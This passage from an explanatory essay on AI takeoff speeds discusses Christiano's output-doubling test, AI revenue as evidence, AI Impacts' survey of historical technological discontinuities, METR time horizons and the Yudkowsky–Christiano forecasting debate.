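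Good performance on separate tasks has also not made AI able to replace whole workers. Brand and Burnham warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that projects like those in the index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do entire jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, the best ones scored 65 percent on average in October 2026. In a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2, Hong found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

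### World output and AI revenue

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that output currently doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling would require much faster growth, about 19 percent a year.

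*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of what could pass this test, in which AI can do anything people can and its output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100, and AI matches it in year 0.

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 101 |
| −3 | 4 | 104 |
| −2 | 11 | 111 |
| −1 | 33 | 133 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and normal growth in human output would take it past double. Output then doubles again in a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow. But it grows by only about 10 percent in the first two of those four years and by 80 percent in the last two. If AI output quadrupled every year, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. Both versions follow a smooth curve,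 so Christiano's test measures speed, not discontinuity.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps. Tom Davidson's model predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the two sides mostly disagree about what happens before powerful AGI exists. He expects weaker AI to have transformed the world by then. In a later comment, he suggested using revenue to judge who is right. On the slow view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while on the fast view they might earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion.

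That range covers six factors of ten, and Christiano treated each as equally likely. He guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, which is past the first two. That ruled out a third of the possibilities on the fast view, so he thought the odds should move towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. If revenue reached $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

Christiano thought that the technology of the time could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress. At $50 billion, his method favors a slow takeoff by a factor of about 2.6. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would then give a slow takeoff a probability of about 72 percent.

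Byrnes rejected the calculation. He does not think language models are an early form of AGI, so he can believe in a fast takeoff without predicting how much money they will make. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could make at least $1 billion a year, since translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect other AI to stop short of transforming the world, and should say roughly where it will stop.

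A factor of 2.6 at $50 billion is probably too high, because the first billions should not have surprised anyone. But each further increase makes it harder to argue that today's AI will have only a modest effect.

World output is also an imperfect measure of AI's effects. Suppose AI makes half of the things people buy ten times cheaper without changing the price of the rest. The whole basket then costs 55 percent of what it did, and if that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50 percent. An enormous difference in AI's ability barely changes the total, because most of the cost comes from things AI cannot yet make cheaply. Since robots remain expensive, physical work could hold down growth in this way while AI became extremely capable at everything else. In a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a commenter argued that weak economic effects count only against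 a slow takeoff with large economic consequences, and do not show that ability will jump.

The greatest difficulty for Christiano's prediction may be that AI revenue has too little time to grow. If it started at $50 billion and tripled every year, it would take almost five years to pass $10 trillion. If AGI arrived and growth became explosive before then, the takeoff would probably be fast by his test, even if AI's abilities had stayed on trend.

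## How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts began collecting possible jumps in technology in 2015 to find out how often they happen, and published its main results in April 2020. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to syphilis deaths.

The AI Impacts researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of past jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each suggestion they took up, they looked for historical data on something people cared about. For a new cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, this could be how much cotton one worker cleans in a day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth. They gave up on many suggestions for lack of data and had around fifty left to start or finish.

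AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so the trends it studied probably contain more of them than most trends do. It therefore treats its results as "a loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar technologies. But it examined some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed a few jumps.

Korzekwa (2020) gives an example of the measurement in *Description vs simulated prediction*. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span of a suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge exceeded the record by more than 500 metres, about 130 years of progress at that rate.

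The SS Great Eastern, a ship launched in 1858, shows how much the choice of curve can matter. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The researchers had no long record of ship sizes in general, so they compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships and found that it was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships had grown more like a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. No ship launched in 1858 could have been much earlier, however large, because the curve reached unlimited size about a decade later.

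### What the search found

The researchers found that 63 events produced 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Only 20 of the 88 were robust. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century.

| Event | Measure | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
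| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 |
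| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of one in any given year, yet these discontinuities made up 14 percent of its total progress. Such rare jumps can account for this much progress because each is so large. For example, if a technology improves steadily for 614 years and also jumps once by 100 years' worth of progress, the jump occurs in 0.16 percent of the years but accounts for 14 percent of the progress.

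The 14 percent matters more for AI because it is roughly the chance that a trend in this collection passes any particular level, such as human ability, during a large jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had thought they were rare because good examples were hard to find, but the researchers later came across many where they had not been looking.

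In 2018, AI Impacts had called the base rate "extremely low", which doesn't fit a rate of one in seven. The rate for technology in general is probably lower than one in seven because of how the researchers chose their trends, but nobody knows how much lower.

Shah titled issue 97 of the Alignment Newsletter with the study's question, "Are there historical examples of large, robust discontinuities?" Based on AI Impacts' evidence, there are such examples.

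### Planes, missiles and bombs

Until 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years, planes gained both speed and range, but the extra speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross, so the record rose suddenly when they did. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the best liners.

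The intercontinental missile also had to reach a certain range, but reaching it required high speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so, like a thrown ball, it has to start faster to go further. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so the first missile able to make it had to be far faster than any plane of the 1950s. When the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7 in August 1957, the shortest time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

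Anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster and their range depended on their speed. Likewise, if AI's work suddenly speeds up once nobody has to check it, people tracking its error rate would have some warning.

Nuclear weapons are harder to explain as a steady trend that passed a threshold. Over the previous thousand years, explosives had gone only from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful. It used a newly discovered source of energy, and its chain reaction needed a minimum amount of material. The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars developing it, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

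Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, although the evidence on cost is weak. The researchers found no discontinuities in the study's three measures of overall value, but value was hard to measure, so they may have missed some. Even if value rarely jumps, this offers little reassurance about AI, because an invention can change the balance of power without being cost-effective.

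### Where jumps were common

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities such as a ship's size that are good to have but are not the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends, such as the cotton cleaned per worker per day, came closer to measuring a product's overall performance. They averaged 0.3 discontinuities each, and none had a large one.

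One likely reason is that a builder can set a record in one feature by sacrificing others. The Great Eastern apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, sent shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. But the shells were small and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The first Atlantic telegraph was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

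AGI is defined by its performance across most intellectual work, so it is more like the measures that rarely jumped than like the size of a ship. This is a reason to put the base rate for a jump in AGI below 14 percent, though six trends are a small sample.

Discontinuities also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7, for example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace warned that she had checked this pattern only quickly. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a sign that more fast progress will follow. There are exceptions, such as the great pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

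Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in ImageNet, an image-labelling contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet helped start the boom in deep learning, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend. That trend was only two years long, so the comparison is a weak test. The study did not include AlphaZero.

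### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had already studied jumps in ship size, tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' selection of technologies. In 2020 he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

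Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust discontinuity, which gave a technology about a 10 percent chance of ever having one. For technologies that do have one, he put the chance at about 1 percent a year, which works out to 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general. For AI he raised the figures to 30 percent and 2 percent a year, but said he had not done this in a principled way.

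The obvious weakness of Sempere's estimate is that he relied on his own judgement and mostly on encyclopedia articles. He acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. A member of AI Impacts pointed out that it had already investigated eight of his technologies. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausibly having big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three of the eight. If about three in seven of his 12 big cases held up, about five of the 50 technologies would have had a large discontinuity, which is close to his own estimate.

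The same researcher objected that the list mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is likely to have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of the broad categories and the same share of the narrow ones, although medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad categories.

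Another commenter thought the exercise nearly useless because almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables. He suggested asking whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. European ships may have improved gradually, but that would not have helped the Aztecs. This is a good objection to using a smooth graph as evidence of safety. The graph still has some use, since a government or company that follows the technology closely can prepare for what it sees coming.

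### The trouble with counting in years

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes discontinuities harder to find in fast-moving fields. A ten-year jump is a 22 percent rise for a technology that improves by 2 percent a year, but a 1,024-fold rise for one that doubles every year. One reader of Grace's results suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technology instead, and suspected that AlexNet would then count as a discontinuity.

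Another commenter gave an example from spending on AI. In 2020 the largest projects cost about $100 million. A secret $1 trillion project would have been 10,000 times as large, but slightly less than four years ahead at the rate the computation used in AI was then growing. AI Impacts would not have recorded it as even a moderate discontinuity.

Measuring a jump in years of progress at the previous rate is still useful for judging how much warning people lose. But a year of progress is a much bigger change in a field where performance doubles every few months than in bridge building, so the absence of ten-year jumps in AI is weak evidence that no dangerous jump will happen.

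The time horizon published by METR, a group that tests AI systems, shows how large a jump in AI would have to be to count as a ten-year discontinuity. It measures the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and early 2025, it doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would be about 17 doublings at once, or a factor of around 145,000. The next model after one that could do one-hour tasks would have to do tasks that take a skilled person more than 70 working years.

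AI models' time horizon grew faster than its earlier trend in 2025, but it did not jump. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, OpenAI's o3 an hour and a half in April, GPT-5 more than two hours in August, and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly five hours in November. This sevenfold increase is large for a single year. It took less than 12 months and would have taken about 20 at the old rate, so the time horizon ended up nearly nine months ahead of the earlier trend. Each model in the series, however, at most roughly doubled the previous figure.

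### What the history means for AI

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how to read such cases. The Wright brothers were a main example in the written discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Christiano thought that so few people had worked on aeroplanes because the first ones were worth little, and that an industry grew up as planes became useful. He argued that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. He concluded that in a crowded industry such as machine learning or computer chips, others will already have found most of the ideas that take little work and have large effects.

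Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but replied that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that adding researchers to a core team often stops helping after about 50. He also denied that there is always an earlier product that can do much of the same job. He thought a small group could still find an important idea that everyone else had missed.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, doubted that the history of other inventions should count for much. He argued that whether there is an algorithm for general intelligence that needs little compute depends on facts about intelligence, and that the effects of earlier inventions such as the telescope have no bearing on those facts. He compared relying on the base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not sell books because most shops don't.

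Shah answered that if new discoveries rarely have an immediate large effect in many different fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. If one technology in twenty had such an effect, he would start from 5 percent for AI and adjust that figure when he learned something special about it. Entirely new physics would have been a good reason to raise the figure for nuclear weapons. He saw no equivalent reason for AI, but would if general intelligence turned out to be a different kind of thing from what neural networks do.

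Most of the progress in AI since then has come from scaling up and refining neural networks, in an industry as crowded as Christiano described. This makes the historical record a better guide to AI than Bensinger thought. But the record cannot rule out a very different method that the industry has overlooked, which is what Byrnes expects.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding forecasts they disagreed on, but they did disagree about how soon AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave a more than 16 percent chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025.

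In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Both solved five of the six problems and failed on the last and hardest. Yudkowsky had thought a gold medal at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so anyone who trusted them equally beforehand should then have favoured Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. This is modest evidence, and it is more about the speed of progress than about jumps. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. A slightly worse version therefore came first, as Christiano expects, but both results came sooner than he thought likely.
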